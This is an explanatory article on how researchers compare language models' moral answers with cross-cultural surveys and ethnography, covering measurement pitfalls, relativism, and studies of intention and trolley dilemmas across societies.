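# Do AI systems share human moral views across cultures?

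## What it means for a model to agree or disagree with human morality

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a very large amount of human writing. Researchers ask these models moral questions and compare their answers with those that people give in surveys and experiments. Societies condemn, permit and require different things, so there is no single human morality to compare the models with.

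Moral views on divorce, for example, differ widely between countries. Evans, Lesage and colleagues (2026), in *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad*, report surveys that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran in 2025. In India 65 per cent of adults called getting a divorce morally unacceptable, as did 55 per cent in Nigeria, compared with 5 per cent in Germany and 4 per cent in Sweden.

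Suppose someone asks a model trained on text from all four countries whether divorce is wrong. It might give the usual Swedish answer, the usual Indian one, or whichever is more common in its training text. It might only describe the disagreement, or it might answer one way in Hindi and another in Swedish. Any of these responses could be taken as agreement with human morality, but most of them would conflict with the views of many people.

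### Four questions about agreement

"Does the model agree with people?" can mean four things, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

*Knowledge* is the easiest to check. It means the model can state correctly what people in a given society believe. If a user asks what share of Indian adults condemn divorce, a model with good knowledge will answer about two thirds.

A model's *default verdict* is the answer it gives to a moral question, such as "Is divorce wrong?", when the user names no country or moral outlook. What the model knows about a society's moral views does not determine this verdict. An anthropologist can accurately describe a community's marriage rules while rejecting all of them, and a model can correctly report Indian opinion while its default answer matches Swedish opinion. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites 2023 research in which default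 answers were closest to public opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries.

*Spread* concerns whether a model's answers vary as much as people's do, both between societies and within them. If a model answers "wrong" every time someone asks about divorce in Nigeria, it gives the majority view and leaves out the other 45 per cent of Nigerians. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can reproduce a country's supposed dominant norm and miss the disagreement within the country. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), which compares models with people on real-life dilemmas, found that the models matched human judgments where people largely agreed but missed the diversity of views where people were split.

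The hardest of the four is *agreement after reflection*, which means that people and models would reach the same moral verdicts if they had more information, heard more arguments and thought for longer. Polls of present opinion cannot show whether they would. "Convergence" can mean either present agreement or agreement after reflection, so any claim of convergence has to specify which.

Designers also disagree about what a model should do with the variety of moral views it finds. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* distinguishes three aims. Under Overton pluralism, a model presents the range of reasonable answers, so it would answer the divorce question with a survey of views. Under steerable pluralism, a user can direct it to answer from a particular perspective, such as a Catholic or a secular one. Under distributional pluralism, its answers match the proportions found in a population,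 so for Nigeria it would answer "wrong" in 55 of 100 runs. Steerability, which is how far instructions or examples can make a model judge by a given moral outlook, is therefore separate from the model's default verdict.

### Norms, dispositions and kinds of disagreement

A *moral norm* is a shared rule about what is right, wrong or required, and people who break it are condemned. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morality*, some scholars reserve "morality" for an individual's sense of right and wrong and "ethics" for a community's standards, while others doubt there is a clear line. Norms as defined here belong to communities. Polls count individual judgments, so they give only indirect evidence of a norm. For example, 30 per cent of Kenyan adults called divorce wrong in 2025, but that figure alone is not enough to tell whether divorced Kenyans face condemnation in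 their communities.

For models, the corresponding term is *moral disposition*, a system's stable tendency to judge or act in a particular way on moral questions. Researchers infer it from the system's answers and choices, and the term implies nothing about inner experience. A model that condemns divorce under one wording of a question and accepts it under another has no stable tendency to compare with human views on divorce.

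Some moral disagreements have nonmoral causes. Suppose one person lives where a divorced woman loses her home and income, and another lives where courts divide the property equally. Both may believe that spouses must not ruin each other and still disagree about whether divorce is wrong. They may also disagree because one of them believes that God forbids divorce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, the philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias coined the term *defusing explanation* for an account that traces a moral disagreement to differing factual beliefs, circumstances, bias or poor reasoning.

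A *fundamental disagreement* is one that would remain if both sides knew the same facts, reasoned well and were impartial. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, contrasts it with superficial disagreement, which would disappear under those conditions. The definition is hard to apply because real disputes rarely take place under such conditions. Fitzpatrick notes that if philosophers define the conditions so strictly that they require near-omniscience, no human can meet them, but if the conditions are modest enough for real people to meet, disagreement could obviously persist under them. Philosophers also disagree about what counts as a failure of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives the example of emotion, which many philosophers treat as a distorting influence and some treat as a legitimate part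 of moral knowledge. It concludes that confident estimates of how much disagreement is fundamental may be premature.

*Revisability* is how readily people or societies give up a norm when facts, arguments, incentives or expectations change. *Reflective stability* is the property of a moral view that survives more information, argument and careful thought. How readily a norm changes does not show whether it is reflectively stable, as the divorce figures illustrate. Evans and colleagues found that the share of Kenyans who call divorce wrong fell from 59 per cent in 2013 to 30 per cent in 2025, while in India it rose from 53 to 65 per cent over about the same period. Kenyans may have thought the matter through, but the law or the economics of marriage may instead have changed, or a younger generation may have replaced an older one without anyone being persuaded.

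### Moral difference, relativism and tolerance

The observation that societies differ in their moral views describes people. Claims about moral truth and tolerance often accompany it but don't follow from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, revised June 2026) explains these distinctions.

Descriptive moral relativism is the empirical thesis that moral disagreements across societies are deep, widespread and much more important than the agreements. The contrast between India and Sweden over divorce does not establish this. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the thesis could not be true. To translate a foreign word as "tree", a translator must assume that its speakers are mostly right about trees; if they seemed wrong about nearly everything, a bad translation would be the likelier explanation. He thought the same applied to a word translated as "wrong".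 Defenders reply that moral words may be more like "amusing" than like "tree", since people can laugh at very different things without the word being mistranslated. Other critics cite prohibitions on lying, stealing and killing that recur across otherwise diverse societies. They also accuse anthropologists of treating cultures as uniform when most contain plenty of dissenters.

Metaethical moral relativism holds that the truth or justification of a moral judgment is relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of some group. "Polygamy is wrong" may therefore be true relative to one society and false relative to another. Disagreement alone does not establish relativism, since people can also disagree about the age of the Earth, which has only one correct answer. If argument could in principle settle most moral disputes, the usual case for relativism would lose its main support.

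Tolerance is the principle that we should not interfere with people who act on moral judgments we reject, at least where reason cannot resolve the dispute. Most philosophers think relativism does not imply tolerance, though many people believe it does. Someone who believes in universal moral truths may also believe that interfering is wrong.

These distinctions limit what a good survey score can prove about a model. In the Pew data, 96 per cent of Nigerians and 5 per cent of Germans call homosexuality morally unacceptable. A model that reproduces both figures has knowledge of opinion in each country, but that does not settle whether either majority is right or whether the model should voice the local majority's verdict to a user in Lagos. *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset for bringing models closer to the values of particular countries, leaves open whether voicing the local view represents a culture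 faithfully or reproduces harmful bias. It also notes that a model that defaults to the average of the user's country may stereotype the user, while one that ignores national tendencies may flatten real cultural differences.

### Where a model's answers come from

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. The result is a *base model*. Given the start of a sentence about divorce, a base model continues it in whatever way the training text makes likely, which may be as a sermon, legal advice or gossip. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant with preferred ways of answering. Students using the university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) build a small chatbot in the same order, first pretraining it and then fine-tuning it.

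Both pretraining and post-training can skew a model's moral answers. Pretraining text over-represents people who write a lot, and it leans heavily towards English. In post-training, developers commonly adjust the model using human raters' preferences between answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* points out that this aligns the model with the preferences of those particular raters, who are a skewed sample if some kinds of people are over-represented among them. Post-training can also make answers more alike. *PLURAL* reports that training on preferences from a given country brought models closer to that country's values and reduced the diversity of their answers.

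When a finished assistant calls divorce acceptable, that judgment may come from the human text it was trained on or from its developers' later choices. Comparing the assistant with its base model helps distinguish the two sources.

### Surveys as a yardstick

Many comparisons between models and countries rely on the World Values Survey, which began in 1981. The European University Institute's *World Values Survey* page lists seven waves of national sample surveys in over 90 countries with a common questionnaire. An eighth wave started in January 2024, with fieldwork planned to run into 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey*.

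The most relevant part is a block of 19 questions about behaviours such as divorce, euthanasia, bribe-taking and cheating on taxes. Respondents rate each from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) uses the answers as model researchers typically do. It rescales each rating to run from −1 to +1 and averages the ratings by country and topic, which gives 1,045 scores across 55 countries to compare with a model's.

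A country's average score can hide how much its people disagree. A country where everybody picks 5 or 6 and a country where half the people pick 1 and half pick 10 can both average 5.5. Missing answers can also distort the average. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) replaced "don't know" and similar responses with zero before averaging. The lowest real answer is 1, so a country with many undecided respondents looks stricter than the people who answered. Pew's polls include a third option, "not a moral issue", which 43 per cent of Australians chose when asked about gambling. *EvalMORAAL* scores that option as 0, halfway between acceptable and unacceptable, although seeing no moral question in gambling is different from being half opposed to it.

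International surveys are especially important because psychologists have drawn so many of their participants from societies that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD). The acronym was introduced to warn that findings about American undergraduates may not apply to people in general, and a model that matches those findings may match only those undergraduates. WEIRD societies also don't share a single moral code. Ninety per cent of Americans condemn extramarital affairs, close to the 92 per cent in both Indonesia and Turkey, compared with 53 per cent of people in France.

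### Why correlation, error and range give different verdicts

Even with perfect survey data, researchers have to decide what counts as a match. In an invented example, 20, 50 and 80 per cent of people in three countries accept divorce, and a model predicts 60, 65 and 70 per cent. The table compares this "compressed" model with a "flat" model that gives the same answer for every country and a "reversed" model that puts the countries in the opposite order.

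| | Country A | Country B | Country C | Correlation with people | Average error (points) | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 50 | 80 | | | 60 |
| Compressed model | 60 | 65 | 70 | 1.0 | 21.7 | 10 |
| Flat model | 50 | 50 | 50 | undefined | 20.0 | 0 |
| Reversed model | 80 | 50 | 20 | −1.0 | 40.0 | 60 |

Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other. Each 30-point step among people corresponds to a 5-point step in the compressed model's predictions, so the points fall exactly on a line and the correlation is 1. It would still be 1 if the model's steps were a tenth of a point. But the predictions miss by 40, 15 and 10 points, or about 22 on average, and in Country A the model predicts majority acceptance where four in five people object. The model has shrunk a 60-point difference between societies to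 10 points. This is *compression of differences*, a model's tendency to show smaller gaps between societies than surveys find.

Any single column can mislead when read alone. The flat model has a lower average error than the compressed one, even though it contains no information about how the countries differ. The reversed model has exactly the right range but puts the countries in reverse order.

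When researchers pool many topics, a model can also correlate well with people without capturing any differences between countries. In the same example, bribery might be accepted by 2, 5 and 8 per cent of people in the three countries, while the flat model predicts 5 per cent everywhere for bribery and 50 per cent everywhere for divorce. Over the six pairs of numbers, the model's correlation with people is about 0.79, entirely because people in all three countries accept divorce more than bribery.

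Published findings diverge in a similar way. In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi and colleagues correlated model scores with survey averages across all countries and topics, and report close agreement for the best models, at about 0.90. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, also by Mohammadi and colleagues, compared variances, or how widely scores scatter around their mean, and reports that models compress the differences between countries. The choice of measure cannot fully explain the divergence, because the variance study tested small, older models such as GPT-2, while the correlation study included much larger ones such as GPT-4o. Both studies also named a country in their prompts, so their scores reflect what models know about each country's views and how much their answers vary between countries. A model could do well on both and still give every user the same default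 verdict on divorce.

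## What fieldwork shows about moral difference between societies

Ethnographers study a society by living in it, usually for a year or more, and learning its language. Unlike pollsters, they can see what happens when somebody breaks a rule. The clearest evidence for a moral norm is that people condemn someone for breaking it. Ethnographers also record what people say the rule is and which words they use for it. One ethnographer, for instance, found that the Orokaiva of New Guinea had a word, *igege*, for a moral prohibition. Their examples included stealing a man's vegetables and taking his dog out to hunt.

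### Practice, stated rule and private opinion

What people do, what they say is right and what they privately think can all differ. Edward Westermarck notes in *Ethical Relativity* (1932) that people in pagan Rome disapproved of abandoning healthy infants but did not think it a very serious offence, and that under the Empire they did it on a large scale. Someone who only counted abandoned infants would conclude that Romans accepted the practice, even though Romans would have said it was wrong if asked.

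People can also admire an act that breaks their society's rules. Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, quote an account of the Sarakatsani, herders in Greece, among whom everyone, even the victims, admires an animal thief who escapes capture. The account adds that the thief's courage does not make the theft lawful.

Two careful observers can also report opposite norms. J. F. Downs wrote that the Navajo of the south-western United States insist on repaying every debt and favour. John Ladd wrote that they see no moral obligation to reciprocate, and that one Navajo man told him, "Thanks, you can do it again some day." Both reports may be accurate. Downs noted that strict exchange was the rule outside close kin, so he and Ladd may have been describing different relationships.

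### Westermarck and Benedict

*Westermarck's Ethical Relativism* places the Finnish scholar Westermarck among the founders of anthropological relativism. He gathered reports of customs from ethnography, history, law and theology, and compared them one practice at a time. He asked what had caused each difference, because he thought only differences with certain causes counted against objective moral truth.

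Some of the differences come from people's circumstances, and others from their beliefs. Many peoples have killed or abandoned frail, elderly parents, and Westermarck found the custom especially common among nomadic hunters, whose frail members could not keep up on the march. People who sacrificed a human victim during a famine or a siege generally thought that a god was threatening all of them and would accept one life instead. Westermarck called this a kind of life insurance, and hardly more cruel than sending thousands of men to die in battle for their country. Such accounts are now called defusing explanations, and he agreed that these cases are not evidence against a single moral truth.

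Westermarck thought other differences could not be explained this way. People have applied much the same rules to wider and wider circles of others, and he attributed this mainly to a widening of sympathy, which varies in reach and strength. He put differences over the treatment of animals in the same group. On his account, two people could agree on every fact about strangers or dogs and still disagree about what people owe them, because only one of the two cared about them.

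The American anthropologist Ruth Benedict was also a relativist, but in *Patterns of Culture* (1934) she criticised this way of working because the usual comparative volumes discuss customs in isolation and ignore how each culture fits together. In an article that year she described a Kwakiutl chief, on the north-west coast of North America, whose sister and niece had died on a journey, perhaps by drowning. The chief treated the deaths as an injury he had to wipe out. His war party found seven men and two children asleep, killed them, and went home feeling better. Benedict argued that each culture selects a few possibilities from the wide range of human behaviour and treats those as normal, so conduct that one society would regard as deranged is expected in another.

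She took the same view of ethics. Gensler's *Values and Cultures* quotes her article as calling morality "a convenient term for socially approved habits". Gensler objects that she could not keep to this view. When she later wrote about racism in the United States, she described it as socially approved and condemned it anyway. This objection applies to her definition of "good" and does not affect her account of the Kwakiutl.

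### The same act with a different meaning

The psychologists Karl Duncker, in a 1939 article, and Solomon Asch, in his 1952 textbook *Social Psychology*, argued that many supposed moral differences come from comparing different acts that share a name. One of Duncker's examples was lending at interest. Medieval borrowers often needed the money to live on, so the lender profited from their distress, whereas modern borrowers often invest the money and the lender takes a share of the gain. People can condemn the first kind of loan and accept the second without changing their view of exploitation.

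Asch discussed the killing of aged parents. Suppose a people believe that the dead live forever in the bodily condition in which they died. They would then see killing a father while he is still vigorous as a son's duty of care, because letting him grow feeble would leave him feeble forever. A visitor horrified by the killing may still agree with the son that children should look after their parents, and disagree only about the afterlife.

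The nomads Westermarck described had the same practice for another reason. When food ran short, somebody had to die, and it seemed more reasonable for the old to die than the young. The old often approved of the custom or even insisted on it. But hardship can't be the whole explanation, because Westermarck also found the practice among peoples who had become fairly comfortable. He attributed its survival partly to inherited habit and partly to a humane wish to end lingering misery.

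Each of these accounts is a factual claim that could be false. If the killing rests on the belief about the afterlife, people who lose the belief should lose their reason to kill. The argument from meaning becomes untestable if its defenders treat every difference in verdict as proof that the two sides understood the act differently, because then no observation could count as a moral disagreement. To avoid that, they have to identify the difference in meaning independently of the verdict.

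### Brandt's study of the Hopi

The American philosopher Richard Brandt tried to find out whether any disagreement would remain after this kind of explanation. For *Hopi Ethics* (1954), he interviewed Hopi people in Arizona about right and wrong, including the treatment of animals. Hopi children sometimes caught birds and kept them on a string as pets. They played with them roughly, and the birds seldom lived long. One informant told him that nobody objected. Brandt thought white Americans of his time generally would object.

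Brandt then looked for a factual belief that could account for the difference. The Hopi did not believe that birds feel no pain, and he found no belief that an animal that suffered would be rewarded in an afterlife. His informants seemed to regard animals as closer to human beings than most white Americans did, which ought to have made the treatment look worse to them. Brandt concluded that part of the disagreement was basic, meaning that two groups could hold the same beliefs about what was happening to the bird and still judge it differently.

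Westermarck had expected cases of this kind to resist explanation, and this is still one of the few in which a philosopher did fieldwork to test the question. It does not show fundamental disagreement, because Brandt looked mainly for differences in factual belief, and poor reasoning or bias could also have played a part. A person can know that a bird feels pain without thinking much about it, and an American who condemned the children's game might have thought just as little about the pain of the chickens they ate. A search like this can also rule out only the explanations the researcher thinks of.

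In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), Michele Moody-Adams argues that the difficulty is more basic. She takes up Duncker's point that acts get their meaning from their whole cultural setting. To show that the Hopi and white Americans disagree about the same act, Brandt would have had to show that it meant the same to both, which he could not do by ruling out a few beliefs about birds. She also rejects the idea that a culture has a single moral outlook. Hopi people can disagree with each other, so a handful of informants cannot settle what "the Hopi" think.

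Her second point is practical, and better sampling would partly address it. Her first point, if it holds, also counts against claims of agreement. If an ethnographer cannot tell whether two peoples with different verdicts are judging the same act, the same problem arises when their verdicts match. Two societies that both praise "respect for elders" might mean quite different things by it.

### Seven kinds of cooperation in 60 societies

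The best-known evidence of agreement comes from the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) used it in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* to test a theory they call morality-as-cooperation, which holds that morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of living together. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven behaviours: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting property.

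The archive's compilers had drawn the sample of 60 societies at random from within six world regions. Each had at least 1,200 pages of ethnography, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year with a working knowledge of the language. Spreading the sample across the world reduces Galton's problem, which is that neighbouring societies may share a norm because one copied it from the other, so counting both would count the same evidence twice.

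Curry and his co-authors collected every paragraph that the archive's indexers had filed under "Ethics" or "Norms", and added others through keyword searches. This gave them 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Two of the researchers coded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or morally bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, coded the 1,426 paragraphs they had judged relevant, and the three then discussed their differences until they agreed.

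Before that discussion, their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.58, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For dividing disputed resources, kappa was only 0.14, because the third coder had counted sharing of any kind.

The 761 paragraphs yielded 962 observations, and 961 of them were approving. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed the thief was not afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk described respect for property as good.

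In the 961 observations, the researchers found an average of 4.4 of the seven values per society across the 60 societies. They found respect for property in 54 societies but the division of disputed resources in only nine. A value may be missing from the record just because no ethnographer wrote about it, and Curry and colleagues did find more of the values in societies with more text. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of beliefs about moralising gods, lists systematically missing data, unrepresentative samples and outdated categories among the common biases of coded ethnographic databases.

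The coding rules also made approval easy to find. Merely mentioning "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as a positive judgment. Words such as "loyalty" and "theft" imply a moral judgment, so an ethnographer who chose them had partly decided the coding. But the coders were also looking for condemnation, and an ethnographer could have reported that some people thought it wrong to help a brother. None of the paragraphs contained any such condemnation, which is good evidence against the view that societies' values vary without limit.

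The study by Curry and colleagues is weaker evidence that morality is only about cooperation. In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that people everywhere also moralise sex and the treatment of the dead. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* objects that the theory neglects disgust. Curry and colleagues suggested in reply to Bloom that much sexual morality may also turn out to be about cooperation, but they had not tested this. The seven behaviours in the study did not include divorce or homosexuality, on which polls find some of the widest gaps between countries.

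### Machine reading of 256 societies

Hand coding is slow, so Alfano and colleagues later used a computer to search the whole archive. They took all 9,653 paragraphs filed under "Ethics", about 1.6 million words on 256 societies (the original 60 and 196 more). They built word lists for the seven values and their opposites. The family list, for example, included "clan" and "nanna". The program then calculated the percentage of words in each paragraph that came from each list.

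In a check against the earlier hand coding, the program gave the right answer for about 80 per cent of paragraphs, but that figure overstates how well it worked. Hand coders had found family values in 138 of the 2,436 paragraphs. The program flagged 579, of which only 110 were correct. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.08 to 0.25 across the seven values. The table shows how these errors affected the estimates for whole societies.

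| Behaviour | Approving observations by hand | Societies by hand (of 60) | Machine estimate, same 60 | Machine estimate, other 196 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 214 | 47 (78%) | 88% | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 44 (73%) | 95% | 88% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 151 | 43 (72%) | 88% | 69% |
| Being brave | 101 | 32 (53%) | 92% | 78% |
| Deferring to superiors | 133 | 35 (58%) | 92% | 81% |
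| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 9 (15%) | 58% | 43% |
| Respecting property | 218 | 54 (90%) | 85% | 76% |

For the same 60 societies, the machine estimate for dividing disputed resources is almost four times the hand count. The bravery figures are not strictly comparable because the machine's list also covered generosity. Alfano and colleagues argue that the program probably overcounts by a similar amount everywhere, since the percentages of moral words were much the same in the original 60 societies and the 196 new ones. They infer that the seven values are about as common in the new societies as in the original ones. This is plausible, but it assumes that the error is similar in societies nobody has yet coded by hand.

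A bigger limitation of the method, which Alfano and colleagues acknowledge, is that counting words cannot distinguish approval from disapproval, so "helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" get the same score. The machine reading therefore shows that ethnographers mention these subjects nearly everywhere when they write about ethics. The evidence that people approve of the behaviours still comes from the 60 societies.

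When Alfano and colleagues read some of the paragraphs themselves, they found apparent exceptions. One ethnographer wrote that the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting, have no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity, and treat healers as their heroes. Alfano and colleagues attribute the exceptions to competition between the seven values, and do not think any society rejects one of them outright. The !Kung passage fits that explanation only loosely, since it describes people who do not prize courage in a fight at all.

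### Who counts as kin, and what wins in a conflict

Even if every society agrees that helping kin is good, people may disagree about who counts as kin. The coding guide gave examples such as helping a brother or caring for a frail relative, but it set no limit on how distant the relative could be. Among the Navajo whom Downs described, that distance mattered, because a close relative could expect help but a more distant one could expect to pay for it.

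Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, also commenting on the 60-society study, cited the Hindu prohibition on killing cows as a moral rule that has nothing to do with cooperation. Curry and colleagues replied that Hindus may see the cow as family, since a common saying is that the cow is "our mother". If "kin" can include even cattle, then we learn very little about who people think should get help from their agreement that kin should be helped.

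The guide left a similar gap in its example about property, a shared norm against stealing "from your group at least". Alfano and colleagues quote a Bedouin view that taking an enemy's cattle is "not robbery but an exploit to be proud of". A Bedouin raider and his victim could both sincerely say that theft is wrong. They disagree about who the rule protects, and Westermarck traced the disagreements that facts would not remove to the same question.

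Shared values can also conflict. The hand coders noted 18 further cases of conflict among the seven values, half of them between family and group. The coders recorded only whether a value was present, so they could not measure how strongly people held it or how people settled such conflicts. They had the impression that some societies put family first and others the group, and that some demanded revenge where others put the peace of the group first. Seven values can be ranked in 5,040 orders, and the coding would be the same for all of them.

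The philosopher David Wong, another commentator, gave an example from a single tradition. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, held that a son should follow what is right rather than his father. Both men valued family, and neither approved of theft. If a language model's answers endorsed all seven values, they would match the values of both men but would not settle whether the son should report his father.

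## Moral judgments measured across societies

An ethnography may record that people value both family and property, but not which they would sacrifice for the other. To find out, researchers give people in many societies the same questions or tasks. The differences they find take three forms.

Societies can agree that one act is worse than another but differ on how much worse. Everyone might judge a deliberate injury more harshly than an accident, for example, but the gap may be wide in one society and narrow in another. Societies can also share values but rank them differently. Two may both value family and group, for instance, but disagree about which comes first. Or one society may condemn what another permits. *Moral Learning* (Nichols, 2026) gives the example of marriage between first cousins, which parts of Korea absolutely forbid and Saudi Arabia permits. In parts of south India, people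 may marry the child of their mother's brother but not the child of their mother's sister.

Whether two societies seem to differ in degree or to reach opposite verdicts depends partly on how the question is asked. Suppose people in one country rate an act 4 out of 10 for acceptability and people in another rate it 6. On this scale, they differ in degree. If the researcher instead asks whether the act is acceptable, yes or no, most people in the first country may say no and most in the second yes, so the two countries seem to reach opposite verdicts.

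### How much intention matters

Courts in the United States and Europe treat deliberate harm as worse than accidental harm, and so do most participants in psychology experiments. Nearly all of those experiments took place in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) tested for this distinction among 322 people in ten societies on six continents. Eight were small-scale societies that lived by hunting and gathering, herding or gardening. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine.

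Participants heard short stories in which someone hit another person, poisoned a village well, stole a bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions the character acted on purpose, and in others by accident, for instance by mistaking someone else's bag for their own. Other versions left out the character's intention and gave either a motive for the act or a reason to avoid it. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and what other people would think of the character.

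Across the ten societies, intent or motive multiplied the odds of a rating one point more severe by about five. (The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) The effect was largest for theft, where the odds rose by a factor of about 20. The factor was 7 for poisoning and only 1.5 for the food taboo, a result the researchers could not confidently distinguish from no effect.

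The effect of intent was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and Barrett and colleagues found no significant overall effect among the Himba, herders in Namibia, or on Yasawa, an island in Fiji. In the theft and poisoning stories, intent mattered a great deal to the two Western samples and little or not at all to the Himba, the Yasawans and the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. Yet participants across the societies considered these two acts the most harmful of the four.

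A second set of stories tested excuses for hitting someone. Almost everywhere, people largely excused a character who hit an attacker in self-defence, or who hit someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire. Insanity and honest mistake (the character thought he was breaking up a real fight) were strong excuses in Los Angeles but no excuse on Yasawa. No society excused a character who sincerely believed that hitting weak people to toughen them up was praiseworthy. Barrett and colleagues suggest that at least a weak belief in objective morality may therefore be close to universal. One story is weak evidence for this, since participants may just have thought that the character should have known the local rule.

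Yasawa is in a region where anthropologists have reported norms against speculating about other people's reasons. The Yasawan answers are consistent with such a norm, because a bystander can see that a man is under attack or that something is on fire, but has to guess whether the man is mistaken or insane.

People who disregard intent in one kind of judgment may still understand it well. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) reports that people in Madagascar expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related, and that the whole community has to repair the damage. But Astuti and Bloch found that the same people understand the role of intention, even in cases of incest. They consider who is to blame separately from what incest would do to society. A question about how "bad" an act is could elicit either judgment. Barrett and colleagues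 partly guarded against this by also asking about punishment and reputation, and the three ratings closely tracked one another.

The samples averaged 32 people per society, and each person heard four of the 16 versions, so only about eight people in a society heard any given version. The differences between societies across all the stories are therefore more reliable than the finding that intent had no effect on one society's response to one story.

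The main result is that the effect ran in the same direction across societies but varied in strength, and in some places it was close to zero. Other researchers have also found tendencies that societies share. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that people in five small-scale and two large-scale societies tended to condemn a wrong less if it happened long ago or far away, or if local authorities approved of it. Petrova (2026), in *Why humans punish*, describes research in two very different societies where people wanted offenders to replace what they had taken and also face a further penalty as a deterrent.

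### One life against five

The trolley problem is a set of stories about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless somebody sacrifices one. In Switch, a man can divert the trolley to a side track, where it will hit one person. In Footbridge, he can push a large person off a bridge to stop it with their body. Loop combines the two: the man diverts the trolley with a switch, but the side track leads back to the five, so they survive only because the one person's body stops it.

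Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers to the Switch, Loop and Footbridge dilemmas from 70,000 visitors to a website, in ten languages. In every country, people endorsed the sacrifice most often in Switch, less often in Loop and least often in Footbridge. Averaged across countries, the rates were 81, 72 and 51 per cent.

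Although the countries shared this order, they varied substantially in how often people endorsed each sacrifice. The average for Footbridge was almost exactly half, so most people in some countries endorsed the push and most people in others did not. The average for Switch was 81 per cent, so countries could differ by just as much and still all have majorities in favour.

Earlier researchers often compared the United States with China or Japan and concluded that Westerners accept sacrifice more readily. Awad and colleagues found the same gap but showed that these comparisons make it look larger than it is, because Americans are among the most willing of the Western samples and the Chinese and Japanese are among the least willing of the Eastern ones.

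To explain the differences, Awad and colleagues looked at relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships. Other studies have shown that people distrust those who endorse sacrifice in these stories, and losing trust could be more harmful where friends are hard to replace. Across the 23 countries with data, willingness to sacrifice rose with relational mobility, with correlations of 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. Asian countries accounted for most of this pattern, but the evidence for distrust came only from Western countries, so the proposed mechanism remains a conjecture in Asia.

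Awad and colleagues attribute the universal order to basic cognitive processes. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they offer no evidence for this. An order found everywhere could also come from norms that every society has, such as rules against attacking people.

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, studied which features of the stories matter in which parts of the world. In Footbridge, unlike in Switch, the man uses bodily force and uses the victim's death as a means of saving the others. An influential American study had found that bodily force made a sacrifice less acceptable, especially when the death was a means. Bago and colleagues repeated its experiments in 45 countries, which they grouped into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters. Participants rated how acceptable the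 sacrifice was on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Trolley stories | Eastern | Southern | Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in the test of bodily force | 381 | 622 | 566 |
| Fall in acceptability when force was needed (points) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.59 |
| Participants in the test of force combined with means | 323 | 690 | 2,971 |
| Bayes factor for the combined effect | 0.6 | 9.4 | about 150 billion |
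| People who found the material confusing, before exclusions | 19.4% | 12.3% | 9.4% |

Bodily force reduced acceptability in all three clusters, and using the death as a means also made a difference in each. The combined effect, in which force matters more when the death is a means, was clear only in the West. Bago and colleagues counted evidence as strong only if the Bayes factor was above 10. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect.

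The Eastern figure of 0.6 is too close to 1 to favour either possibility, so it does not show that the combined effect is absent in Asia. Bago and colleagues had planned for 1,800 people per cluster in this test, and only the Western cluster reached that number. They had excluded 81 per cent of their 27,502 participants, mostly for already knowing the trolley problem or failing an attention check. When they included everyone, they found strong evidence of the combined effect in the Eastern cluster as well. But in a parallel set of stories about a speedboat, the evidence from the Eastern and Southern clusters remained inconclusive even with everyone included.

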